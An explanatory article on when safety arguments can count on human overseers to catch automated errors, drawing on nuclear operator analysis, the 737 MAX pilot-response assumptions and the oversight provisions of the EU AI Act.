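# Human oversight of AI and pilot response credit: when can a safety argument count on a person to catch errors?

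## What does it mean to count on a person to catch a system's errors?

Human oversight means that a person, the overseer, watches or reviews an automated system's work and steps in when the system errs. Pilots oversee autopilots, and control-room operators oversee the protection systems of nuclear reactors. A growing number of people oversee artificial intelligence (AI), such as radiologists who check the findings of image-reading software and engineers who approve code that a language model has written. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight of AI by its purpose, which is to mitigate the risks of using a system for a specific task. They judge its effectiveness by how far it makes harm less likely and less severe.

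Safety assessors sometimes give a system response credit, which means they lower their estimate of its risk, or relax the requirements for its other safeguards, because they expect a person to notice a failure and correct it. Nuclear engineers speak of "taking credit" for operator actions. According to GlobalSpec's summary of ANS-58.8, the American nuclear standard on operator response times, designers may take credit only for actions that meet certain time tests. Otherwise the plant needs automatic protection or a redesign.

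The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described a clear case in its *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997). In November 1995, the company that ran the Prairie Island nuclear plant tested the emergency pipe meant to supply cooling water after an earthquake and found that it could not deliver the flow specified in the plant's design documents. The company's safety analysis relied on operators to make up the difference by shutting off nonessential uses of cooling water. It assumed they would have at least an hour to do this because a canal would stay usable for that long, although nobody had qualified the canal to withstand an earthquake. The NRC objected that operators might omit a step or take a wrong one, with consequences that the plant's approved analysis did not cover, and it took enforcement action.

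Requiring a person to be present is different from granting credit for the errors that person is expected to catch. Suppose a hospital buys software that looks for bleeding in head scans, and a radiologist must sign every report. If the hospital demands the same accuracy from the software as it would without the radiologist, it has imposed a duty but granted no credit. It grants credit when it accepts less accurate software because it expects the radiologist to catch the mistakes. One can test for credit by removing the overseer from the assessment and checking whether any other requirement would have to become stricter. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act imposes a duty by requiring people to oversee high-risk AI systems, but that duty alone does not settle whether another requirement can be relaxed in return.

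The distinction matters most when the overseer fails. If the overseer was only an addition, the other safeguards remain as strong as before, but if the assessor granted credit for the overseer, the safeguard that would have caught the error may be missing or weaker. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore limits the credit manufacturers may take for pilots. Under its system safety guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, manufacturers rate the severity of each failure condition (the effect of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people in it). They may take into account the crew's ability to recognise the condition and respond, which can lower the rating. However, crew action should not serve "in lieu of appropriate system design", and manufacturers should also consider what happens if the crew acts late or does nothing. On the Boeing 737 MAX, pilots' responses did not match the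 assumptions behind the severity rating, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

### The links between a failure and its correction

Counting on a radiologist to catch a software error means counting on a chain of events. A sign of the failure has to appear, such as a bright patch on a scan that the software has marked as clear. The radiologist has to notice the patch and understand that it is a missed bleed rather than a harmless blemish in the image. She has to decide to overrule the software. She also needs a program that lets her change the report and the hospital's authority to do so. Then she has to act, and the correction has to arrive within the available time, which runs from the first sign of the failure to the moment when correction can no longer prevent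 the harm.

The chance that the whole chain holds is a product:

P(success) = P(sign) × P(notices | sign) × P(understands | notices) × P(decides | understands) × P(has power | decides) × P(acts | has power) × P(in time | acts)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor is the probability that a link holds given that all the earlier links hold. The equation is the chain rule of probability and does not assume that the links are independent. If each of seven links holds 95% of the time, the product is 0.95 to the seventh power, or about 70%. If one link drops to 50%, the product falls to about 37%. The product cannot exceed its smallest factor, so even excellent training in how to act helps very little when no sign appears.

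The conditions attached to each factor also limit what counts as evidence for it. If an experimenter tells radiologists that a scan contains an error and asks them to find it, the experiment measures how well they understand an error once they have been alerted to it. The result is weak evidence of whether they would have noticed the error at the end of a shift, among a hundred scans without errors. Several factors can also fall together. Fatigue makes a person both less likely to notice a sign and less willing to challenge the machine, so multiplying averages from separate experiments with rested people overestimates the chance that a tired person will catch an error.

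The NRC calculates the chance of operator error in a similar way. Its method, IDHEAS-ECA, divides a task into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams, and the task fails if any function it requires fails. Pc is the probability that people make a mistake even though they have enough time, and Pt is the probability that the action takes longer than the time available. The overall probability of failure is 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt), so with a Pc of 10% and a Pt of 20%, the operators fail 28% of the time.

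*The NRC's New Human Reliability Analysis Method IDHEAS-ECA* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra) explains that mistakes people make because they feel hurried belong in Pc, while Pt covers only cases in which time runs out. The field has decades of practice, but the paper reports that the available data on human error were limited enough that NRC staff filled gaps with interpolation and engineering judgment.

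*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) draws on philosophy, psychology and law to derive comparable conditions for AI oversight. As *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) restates the result, an overseer is effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access (the means of knowing what the system is doing), self-control and fitting intentions. Intentions are easy to overlook in an engineering diagram. Gaube and colleagues point out that productivity targets may reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. A capable overseer with a good screen and full authority may then still have reasons to let an error go.

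### In the loop, on the loop

Discussions of AI often refer to two arrangements. With a human in the loop, no output takes effect until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, liken the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The same car can use both arrangements. If it asks the driver to confirm every lane change, the driver is in the loop for lane changes. If it picks its own route and the driver can overrule it, the driver is on the loop for routing. When the car brakes in an emergency, it acts too fast for anyone to correct it, so the last factor in the product is close to zero however alert the driver is.

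An overseer on the loop lets an error through by not reacting. In the loop, the output waits for the person's answer, which eases the time pressure, but a person who clicks "approve" without looking still lets errors through. Baum and Laux conclude that such a person is in the loop but provides no oversight. They would reserve the term "human oversight" for a role on the loop, though they accept that one person may hold both roles. Response credit can rest on either arrangement, and in both it depends on what the person does.

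One reason people in a good position to catch errors still miss them is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output, or to miss what it doesn't flag, despite evidence against it. A radiologist shows the second form when she passes a scan with a visible bleed because the software marked nothing. Sterz and colleagues report that the remedies researchers have tried, such as training overseers or showing them the system's confidence in its output, seem to work inconsistently. A subtler version develops over time. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has come to follow the warning system's model. She can still overrule the system, but her judgment is no longer fully independent of it, and she may well miss the same cases.

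### What a reviewer adds and takes away

An overseer can fail by accepting a wrong output or by rejecting or changing a correct one. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) therefore treats oversight as a problem in signal detection, the branch of psychology concerned with telling a signal from noise. The detection rate is the share of the system's errors that the overseer notices. The false override rate is the share of the system's correct outputs that the overseer wrongly rejects or changes. Error prevalence is the share of all outputs that are wrong. Suppose an editor checks 100 machine-translated sentences and 10 are wrong, so error prevalence is 10%. If she spots 8 of the 10, her detection rate is 80%, and if she wrongly rejects 3 of the 90 correct sentences, her false override rate is about 3%.

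The two rates tend to rise and fall together, because a more suspicious reviewer flags more of everything. A detection rate on its own therefore proves little, since a reviewer who rejects every output catches 100% of the errors.

These rates matter for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A developer might argue that its coding model is safe to use inside the company because engineers approve every change before it runs. That argument depends on the engineers' detection rate, even if nobody has measured it.

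Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 2% are wrong. A reviewer corrects 70% of the errors but also changes 5% of the correct outputs to wrong ones.

| | Reviewer lets it stand | Reviewer changes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Correct outputs | 9,310 | 490 | 9,800 |

The reviewer corrects 140 of the 200 errors but introduces 490 new ones, so the total rises to 550. Only 22% of the reviewer's 630 changes are improvements. Neither of the reviewer's two rates looks very bad, but correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly changing 5% of the correct outputs adds more errors than fixing 70% of the wrong ones removes.

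In general, if p is the error prevalence, d the detection rate and f the false override rate, review reduces errors only when p × d is greater than (1 − p) × f. With this reviewer's rates, more than about 6.7% of outputs must be wrong for review to help. At a prevalence of 10%, the reviewer would cut 1,000 errors to 750, but at 0.5% they would turn 50 errors into more than 500. A reviewer who reduced errors in an early version of a system can therefore increase them as the system improves, even if the reviewer's skill stays the same. Sterz and colleagues report a related objection to human oversight itself, which is that developers often build AI systems precisely to outdo human experts. A less accurate person can still improve a more accurate system's results, but only by correcting more errors than they introduce.

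Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, and often they are not. In the example, review reduces missed errors from 200 to 60 but adds 490 false overrides. Leaving aside the reviewer's wages, review is therefore worthwhile if a missed error is more than 3.5 times as bad as a false override (490 divided by 140). If a missed bleed is a hundred times worse than an unnecessary second scan, review reduces the total harm from the equivalent of 20,000 unnecessary scans to 6,490, and the hospital should keep the radiologist. If both mistakes are equally bad, as they might be when someone sorts routine letters into two trays, review does more harm than good.

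*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same reasoning to measured rates, though its overseers are language models, not people. Showing them a detailed record of how another system had reached its answer cut their miss rate from 1.4% to zero but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. When half the work was flawed, the detailed record was worth showing only if a missed error was about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. Real systems seldom err that often. If only 2% of the work were flawed and the rates stayed the same, a missed error would have to be about 735 times as harmful.

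Someone who wants credit for the reviewer in the 10,000-output example could truthfully report that missed errors fell from 200 to 60. Whether this drop supports the credit depends on the consequences of the 490 false overrides and on which errors make up the 60. A reviewer may catch 70% of errors overall but almost none of the rare kind that does the most harm.

The NRC's notice also describes a gap of that sort at the Salem nuclear plant. In March 1996 the company that ran the plant changed its emergency procedures, leaving operators less time to switch the source of the reactor's emergency cooling water. The new plan assumed 11.3 minutes for the switch after a small leak. Time was tightest if one valve failed to close automatically, but the company's simulator could not reproduce that failure. The company's evaluations of its crews therefore left out the extra steps the failure would require,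 and its analysis left out credible operator mistakes. The NRC found that the company lacked adequate evidence for the shorter time.

General standards do not necessarily fill such a gap. In 1995 the NRC's staff proposed to settle an open question about which operator actions needed automation by endorsing ANS-58.8, the standard on response times. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety advised against the endorsement because the technical basis for the standard was not available for review. The same objection applies to a pilot, a radiologist or an engineer who approves a model's code. Before a safety argument takes credit for any of them, there should be evidence that the person can carry out each step in catching an error.

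## How did aircraft certification count on pilots, and what failed on the 737 MAX?

Before an airliner can enter service, its manufacturer has to show regulators that the aircraft stays acceptably safe when its systems fail. In a functional hazard assessment early in the design, engineers list the ways each function could fail and rate how bad each failure would be. The rating determines how rare the failure must be and how much evidence the manufacturer has to produce. Engineers give credit for pilots' responses at this stage, so a mistake about how pilots will respond carries over into the design.

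*System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B), published by the FAA in 2024, contains the current version of the scheme. It sorts failures that affect safety into four classes. Boeing used the same four names when it assessed the 737 MAX.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
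| Major | Significantly smaller safety margin or significantly more work, possibly some injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margin, an overloaded crew, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that flies 3 million hours a year, these limits allow a given major failure condition about 30 times a year, a hazardous one about once every three years, and a catastrophic one about once every 330 years.

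A lower class also permits a simpler design and a lighter analysis. No single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, so engineers have to add a second sensor, a backup or some other protection. That rule does not apply to a major condition, so one reliable part may be enough. If a system is not complex, the manufacturer can show by reasoning alone that a major condition is rare enough. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions usually require a detailed analysis that includes numbers.

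Pilots affect a failure's rating in two ways. The failure can add to their workload, and it is rated hazardous if the workload becomes so heavy that the crew can't be relied on to perform its tasks accurately or completely. Response credit, which counts on the pilots to respond to the failure, lowers the rating.

A fault that pushes the aircraft's nose toward the ground is catastrophic if nobody corrects it, because the aircraft crashes. If the crew corrects it promptly and the only result is extra work, the condition is major, and the manufacturer may let it happen 10,000 times as often. At that rate, crashes from this fault would stay as rare as one in a billion flight hours only if crews failed to correct it no more than once in 10,000 occurrences. If they failed once in ten, the example fleet could lose three aircraft a year. Manufacturers do not have to demonstrate the 1-in-10,000 figure,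 because the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify crew error.

### MCAS and the assumptions about pilots

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous generation of 737s. Boeing found during the preliminary design that the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Its remedy included the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), an automatic function that moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The NTSB describes how the original version worked:

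1. MCAS became active when the pilots were flying by hand, the flaps were fully retracted and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold.
2. It moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
3. Once the measured angle fell below the threshold, it moved the stabiliser back.
4. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

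A false reading from one sensor was enough to start this sequence. If the sensor stuck at a high value, the third step never happened, and each correction by the pilots gave them only five seconds before the cycle repeated. To end it, they had to flip two cutout switches, which disconnected the electric trim, and then trim the aircraft by hand.

Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS would activate when it should not. It rated two such failure conditions in the normal range of flight as major, including one in which MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as its design allowed. Boeing told the NTSB that its assessment relied on assumptions that included these four:

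- Crews would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counteract it with the flight controls in the normal way, without a specific procedure.
- Countering the failure would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot would act immediately to reduce the extra force on the controls, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- Trained crews would follow the procedures they had memorised for dealing with the failure.

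Boeing applied these assumptions to flight controls on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. The third closely follows a passage in the FAA's flight-test guide that classes certain control forces as short-term on the assumption that the pilot will trim them away at once. The passage includes no measurements of how fast a surprised airline crew reacts. Boeing worded the fourth as a requirement that crews "shall" follow their procedures, but that does not show how often crews do so.

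Boeing also tested pilots in an engineering simulator, moving the simulated stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose going down, and feel the control column getting heavier, all of which pointed to a trim problem.

A real sensor fault would also have set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the wing is about to stall. Alerts would have shown the crew that the airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. Boeing did not simulate the sensor fault, so none of these warnings appeared in the test. They were also missing from the stabiliser safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed.

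Boeing explained that it had wanted to see how pilots responded to an unwanted MCAS movement, whatever its cause. That approach works if the movement is the only sign of the failure that pilots encounter. On the MAX, the bad sensor that triggered MCAS also set off other warnings, which changed the task the pilots faced. Boeing had tested its assumption without reproducing those conditions. The test supported the claim that pilots recognise a trim problem when little else seems wrong, but did not show whether they would recognise one while the control column shook and their instruments disagreed.

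The missing warnings also mattered because the severity rating depends partly on crew workload. Even if pilots eventually found the right response, the extra alerts might have raised their workload from the "significant" increase of a major condition to the "excessive" level of a hazardous one. In March 2016, Boeing revised MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. Pilots evaluated the hazards again in a motion simulator, and Boeing left the rating unchanged.

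### Three crews with the same kind of fault

The NTSB used the preliminary accident reports to compare three flights. On each flight, the left angle-of-attack sensor read falsely high, the captain's stick shaker activated, and airspeed and altitude alerts appeared.

The first flight, operated by Lion Air, landed safely. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and the crew trimmed it back up. This happened several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain flipped the cutout switches, turned them back to normal, saw the problem return almost immediately and cut the trim off again. The crew worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabiliser, and flew the rest of the way with manual trim.

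On its next flight, on 29 October 2018, the same aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with a different crew, and all 189 people on board died. The first officer asked air traffic control to confirm the aircraft's altitude and later its speed. The crew countered the first two MCAS movements and then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew trimmed the nose back up each time but did not fully counter the last few movements.

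Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 59 degrees higher than the right. The captain only partly reversed the first MCAS movement. He fully countered the second, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data indicate they used them. They then had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim, which suggests that the switches were no longer in the cutout position. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

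The successful Lion Air crew is the best evidence for Boeing's assumptions, since its members recognised the problem, used the runaway stabiliser checklist and landed without exceptional measures. But they stopped the trim only after several movements, and the captain switched it back on once. The NTSB found that this crew's response, too, did not match Boeing's assumptions. Boeing had expected crews to recognise continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabiliser. On these flights the trim moved in bursts, with a pause after each correction, which may have made it look less like the failure that pilots had trained for.

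The Ethiopian crew's response failed at a later step. In November 2018, the FAA had ordered a change to the flight manual, telling pilots to set the switches to cutout and leave them there. Four months later, this crew identified the right switches, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim, and knowing which switches to use did not give them a manageable way to recover.

Two of the three flights crashed, which shows that a "major" rating was unsafe for this combination of failure, warnings and procedure. The crashes don't give a failure rate for pilots in general, because investigators chose these flights after the crashes.

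### What the NTSB asked for

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how multiple alerts could affect pilots. FAA rules already required alerts to be easy to notice and understand when several occurred together. The gap lay in the safety assessment, where a manufacturer could assume a correct response without examining all the alerts that would accompany the failure. In a letter to the head of the FAA, the NTSB (2019) asked the agency to take these steps:

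- Make Boeing consider every possible cockpit alert in the 737 MAX assessments that relied on immediate and appropriate action by pilots, and improve the design, procedures or training where necessary (A-19-10).
- Apply the same requirement to manufacturers of other US-certificated transport aircraft (A-19-11).
- Tell foreign regulators about the problem and encourage them to check their own processes (A-19-12).
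- Develop robust methods for validating assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to serious failures (A-19-13).
- Write those methods into regulations and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions that existing guidance permits (A-19-14).

The NTSB made two further recommendations for systems that help crews decide what to do first when several alerts go off at once. It cited Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its airspeed probes became blocked. French investigators had concluded that the crew could not quickly diagnose the problem from the sequence of failure messages.

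A committee that the US transportation secretary appointed after the accidents was less critical. It judged FAA certification effective overall but wanted to expand system safety assessments, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Panel Calls FAA Aircraft Certification Process ‘Effective,’ Urges Enhanced Safety Measures* (2020). The two views are compatible, because certification can work well for most failures and still have a serious weakness where it depends on pilots.

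### Earlier warnings

Officials and manufacturers had known about this weakness for years. The FAA's *Commercial Airplane Certification Process Study* (2002), conducted by a team with members from both groups, found that the processes for determining and validating human responses to failure needed improvement. No method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design, and the study called the existing qualitative methods "not very satisfactory". It also found no reliable process for checking that the assumptions in safety assessments held once airlines were operating the aircraft.

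The team accepted that crews can handle a single failure in the vast majority of cases, especially when alerted to it. It was concerned about exceptions such as the Birgenair Boeing 757 that crashed off the Dominican Republic in 1996. The captain noticed during take-off that his airspeed indicator was wrong, and two other airspeed displays were working. Later his indicator showed 350 knots and an overspeed warning sounded, followed immediately by the stick shaker, which warned of the opposite problem, an approaching stall. The crew became confused and let the aircraft stall.

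Another case closely resembles the two Lion Air flights. In December 1999 a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 took off from Stansted with a faulty roll-angle display on the captain's side. The crew did not respond correctly despite at least 14 alerts from a comparison buzzer and two spoken warnings from the flight engineer, and the aircraft crashed 55 seconds after take-off. On the previous flight, a different captain had recognised the fault, handed control to the first officer and switched to another data source. Assessors normally rated the failure of one such display as minor or major, but they could learn little from one crew's success about what the next crew would do. The FAA team noted that crews' ability to react correctly seemed to vary widely.

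An FAA specialist had proposed reflecting this variation by having assessors give each design no, partial or full credit, depending on how easily a crew could detect the failure, decide what to do and act. The team cautioned that verifying such a method would take significant effort. In a 2006 safety report, the NTSB again raised concerns about assessments of safety-critical systems that left out failures in how people and machines interact.

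### The four-second response

Another questionable assumption was about how quickly pilots would respond to a malfunction. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), an industry review of the investigations that followed the accidents, traces this assumption to instructions for test pilots. In a test flight, the pilot waits before correcting a deliberate malfunction, to imitate an ordinary pilot's delay. The instructions allow one second to recognise the problem and one to three seconds to start reacting.

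The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that examined the MAX's certification, found that manufacturers seemed to have turned these instructions into a design assumption that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. Unlike a test pilot, an airline pilot on a routine flight doesn't know in advance which malfunction will occur or how to respond to it. The panel found no studies that supported the FAA's times. Several FAA studies had found that general aviation pilots could take many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. Those pilots may differ from airline crews, but a NASA study of active airline pilots also found substantially longer times than the guidance allowed, even for events the pilots expected.

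On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds. The captain began to trim against it about three seconds after it stopped, roughly 12 seconds after the movement began. He may have pulled on the column sooner, but he took about three times the four-second figure to begin the trim correction that Boeing's assumptions called for.

### Credit for pilots under the present rules

Under the provisions of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 that GAMA reproduces, manufacturers of large airliners will have to base their assumptions about pilot response times on test data, analysis or other technical validation before the FAA can approve a new or amended design. This requirement takes effect only after the FAA issues regulations following an expert review. The act also directs the FAA to have manufacturers evaluate new aircraft types with airline pilots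 of varying experience.

In August 2024 the FAA replaced its 1988 guidance with AC 25.1309-1B. Paragraph 5.3.5 deals with cases in which a design meets the safety rules only if somebody recognises a failure and responds. The manufacturer should verify three things:

- The system actually provides the expected indication, across the various causes of the failure, phases of flight and operating conditions.
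- The crew will in fact recognise the indication.
- The crew has a reasonable expectation of completing the required action successfully and in time.

The FAA advises manufacturers to consult pilots, engineers and human factors specialists, who study how people work with equipment. Manufacturers should also consider service experience and the chance that the crew performs the action badly. If the crew might not respond in time, the manufacturer should work out which tasks or systems to change. Under paragraph 8.2, any credit for the crew's response should be consistent with relevant service experience and acceptable human factors evaluations. The action must not require exceptional skill or strength, or interfere with other safety tasks.

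These checks would have given an FAA reviewer good reason to question the MCAS simulator test, since a faulty sensor is one of the causes the manufacturer should consider. The FAA's advice on failures with a common cause lists sensors that supply several systems. But paragraph 5.3.5 does not explicitly require a test with every alert the failure would produce. Specialists' conclusions "may need" confirmation in a simulator or in flight if the situation is complex. If the specialists consider the indications recognisable and the workload acceptable, the manufacturer may treat the corrective action as satisfactorily accomplished.

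That last step turns a judgment about what crews can do into an assumption that they will do it. A design either qualifies for the credit or needs changing, without the partial credit that the FAA specialist had proposed by 2002. A team that repeated Boeing's reasoning could still decide that a turning trim wheel and a heavy control column were recognisable. So whether the new guidance prevents a similar mistake depends heavily on how closely reviewers examine the conditions behind that decision. The circular is also not binding, so manufacturers may propose another way to comply with the regulation.

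Paragraph 7.9.1 offers stronger protection when a manufacturer cannot validate an assumption that is critical to its case. The manufacturer should then make the analysis or the design more conservative, or show that its conclusions hold despite the uncertainty. For a function like MCAS, engineers could rate the failure as if pilots would respond late, or require two sensors to agree before MCAS moves the stabiliser. The FAA allows manufacturers to relax some of this extra caution later if data gathered in service justify it.

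Industry has meanwhile worked on the methods that the NTSB requested. In 2023 GAMA noted that there was no guidance on how to validate assumptions about crews in a hazard assessment. It urged manufacturers to develop a method that uses representative pilots and realistic response times. It also recommended testing pilots' responses both in isolation and in combination with other cockpit systems, including systems that a design change does not alter.

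The following year, GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) set out a voluntary method that starts from possible crew errors. Analysts break the crew's work into tasks and identify plausible mistakes in each, such as turning a knob the wrong way or misreading a display. They rate the consequences, look for features that would prevent or limit the harm, and rate the consequences again. For errors in normal conditions, GAMA recommends a final rating no worse than major. It sets no limit for errors crews make while responding to a failure, because the failure itself already has a certain severity.

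GAMA also explains why simulator tests alone are not enough. Many errors are too rare to appear in a short series of tests, and an experimenter who tries to provoke one may have to prime the pilot in a way that changes the result. GAMA's method helps engineers find errors they might otherwise overlook, but it does not estimate how often crews will make them. GAMA tells manufacturers to assume that no validated method can reliably predict this.

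## Which AI rules rely on a human overseer, and what do they ease in return?

An aircraft manufacturer that counts on its crews' response must state that assumption in a safety assessment, where a regulator can challenge it. AI laws rely on people less openly. Some provisions require a human overseer without easing any other requirement. Others lift requirements from a system or a decision because a person takes part, which comes close to granting response credit, and the European Union's AI Act contains both kinds.

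### The duty to arrange oversight

The EU AI Act puts most of its requirements on high-risk systems. Some of these are regulated products, such as certain medical devices, or the AI components that keep such products safe. Others are used in areas listed in Annex III, including education, credit scoring and asylum. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reports a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

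Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance.
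- (b) Remain aware of the risk of automation bias.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly.
- (d) Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These points correspond to most of the steps between a failure and its correction. A radiologist whose software meets all five knows where the software tends to fail, has some warning that she may trust it too readily, and can overrule it. But none of the points covers how much time she has to act, and Article 14 sets no response time, detection rate or false override rate. The word "effectively" suggests that results matter, but paragraph 4 covers only what overseers are equipped to do.

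A single required detection rate would make little sense in the EU AI Act, which covers both exam marking and medical devices. The FAA sets no such rate either, but it advises manufacturers to verify the pilot responses they count on, whereas Article 14 of the Act has no comparable step.

Article 14 also grants no credit for human oversight. Paragraph 2 directs oversight especially at risks that remain after the provider has met the act's other requirements, including accuracy and data quality. A provider can't justify selling less accurate software by saying that someone will oversee it. It could still take credit informally by counting on the overseer when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and Article 14 would not require it to show how many errors that overseer catches.

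Article 14(5) adds a stricter check for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose each checker accepts 30% of false matches and rejects 5% of true ones. If their mistakes are independent, only 9% of false matches get past both, but almost 10% of true matches are rejected by at least one. If both look at the same blurred image beside the same confidence score, they may make the same mistakes, and the second checker then adds little. National or EU law may waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, although a false match in those fields can lead to arrest or deportation.

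The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's main duty, which is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (paragraph 2). Paragraph 3 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources, so the act sets no limit on how many outputs one person may review in an hour. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If those logs record overseers' decisions, an investigator could use them to see how often overseers changed an output, but would need another way to find out which outputs were wrong.

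None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus cites delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

Systems already on the market by those dates will be exempt from the requirements unless their design changes significantly, and a provider may keep selling new units of an old model. A private hospital could therefore buy image-reading software in 2029 that Article 14 does not cover. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

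Aircraft fall largely outside this scheme. The Omnibus instead requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain civil aviation rules on AI safety components. For some other products, the Commission may limit how Article 14 applies where existing product law gives equal or better protection.

### The clause on automation bias

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, already mentioned it. A European Parliament opinion mentioned experiments and warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgment, but the final recitals, which explain the act's purposes, no longer discuss the problem. The act does not explain why it names only automation bias, although overseers are probably subject to other biases too.

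Laux and Ruschemeier object that the act places the duty on the provider alone. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but automation bias also depends on workload, fatigue, training and whether overseers have to answer for their decisions, and the deployer controls most of these. If a hospital doubles the number of scans a radiologist must read in an hour, she may be more likely to accept the software's findings, whatever warning the provider has put on the screen. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read Article 26(2) together with Article 14 as requiring deployers to address the causes they control. That reading fits the act's purpose, but a deployer could dispute it because Article 26(2) does not mention automation bias.

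Providers may also treat the clause as a duty to display a notice. Laux and Ruschemeier reject the argument that a provider has done enough by supplying the information, whether or not overseers take it in. They argue that because the act requires oversight to be effective, someone has to assess whether the measures work. If courts agree, the clause already implicitly requires evidence.

Enforcing it would be difficult even then. One wrong approval does not prove automation bias, because careful reviewers also make mistakes. Researchers usually establish a bias by studying many decisions in an experiment, and re-enacting a particular workplace's oversight for a court case would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect authorities to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what overseers knew about the bias and check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention.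 Such evidence would expose a reviewer who approves a complex file in two seconds, but it would reveal much less about one who reads every file and still follows the machine's recommendation.

People sometimes disagree about which outputs are wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Langer and colleagues, in which the provider of a hiring tool promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool selects four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is unfair by the provider's rule. The employer may still consider the result fair, since the difference is one person, and EU non-discrimination law relies more on context than on fixed thresholds. Measuring a detection rate requires an agreed list of errors, which a hospital can often compile from later diagnoses but an employer may never have.

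The clause also addresses only excessive trust. A provider could discourage automation bias by constantly displaying doubts about its system's output, which might raise both the detection rate and the false override rate. The extra mistakes would harm the deployer and the people whose correct results an overseer had changed. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted some human error in order to keep decisions in human hands. The clause does not require providers to weigh missed errors against false overrides.

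### Exceptions from high-risk status

The AI Act comes closest to response credit when it decides which systems are high-risk at all. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 6*, as it stood in May 2026, an Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence a decision. This exception applies when the system's intended purpose is one of the following:

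- (a) To perform a narrow procedural task.
- (b) To improve the result of work that a person has already completed.
- (c) To detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless there is "proper human review".
- (d) To perform a preparatory task for an assessment in one of the Annex III areas.

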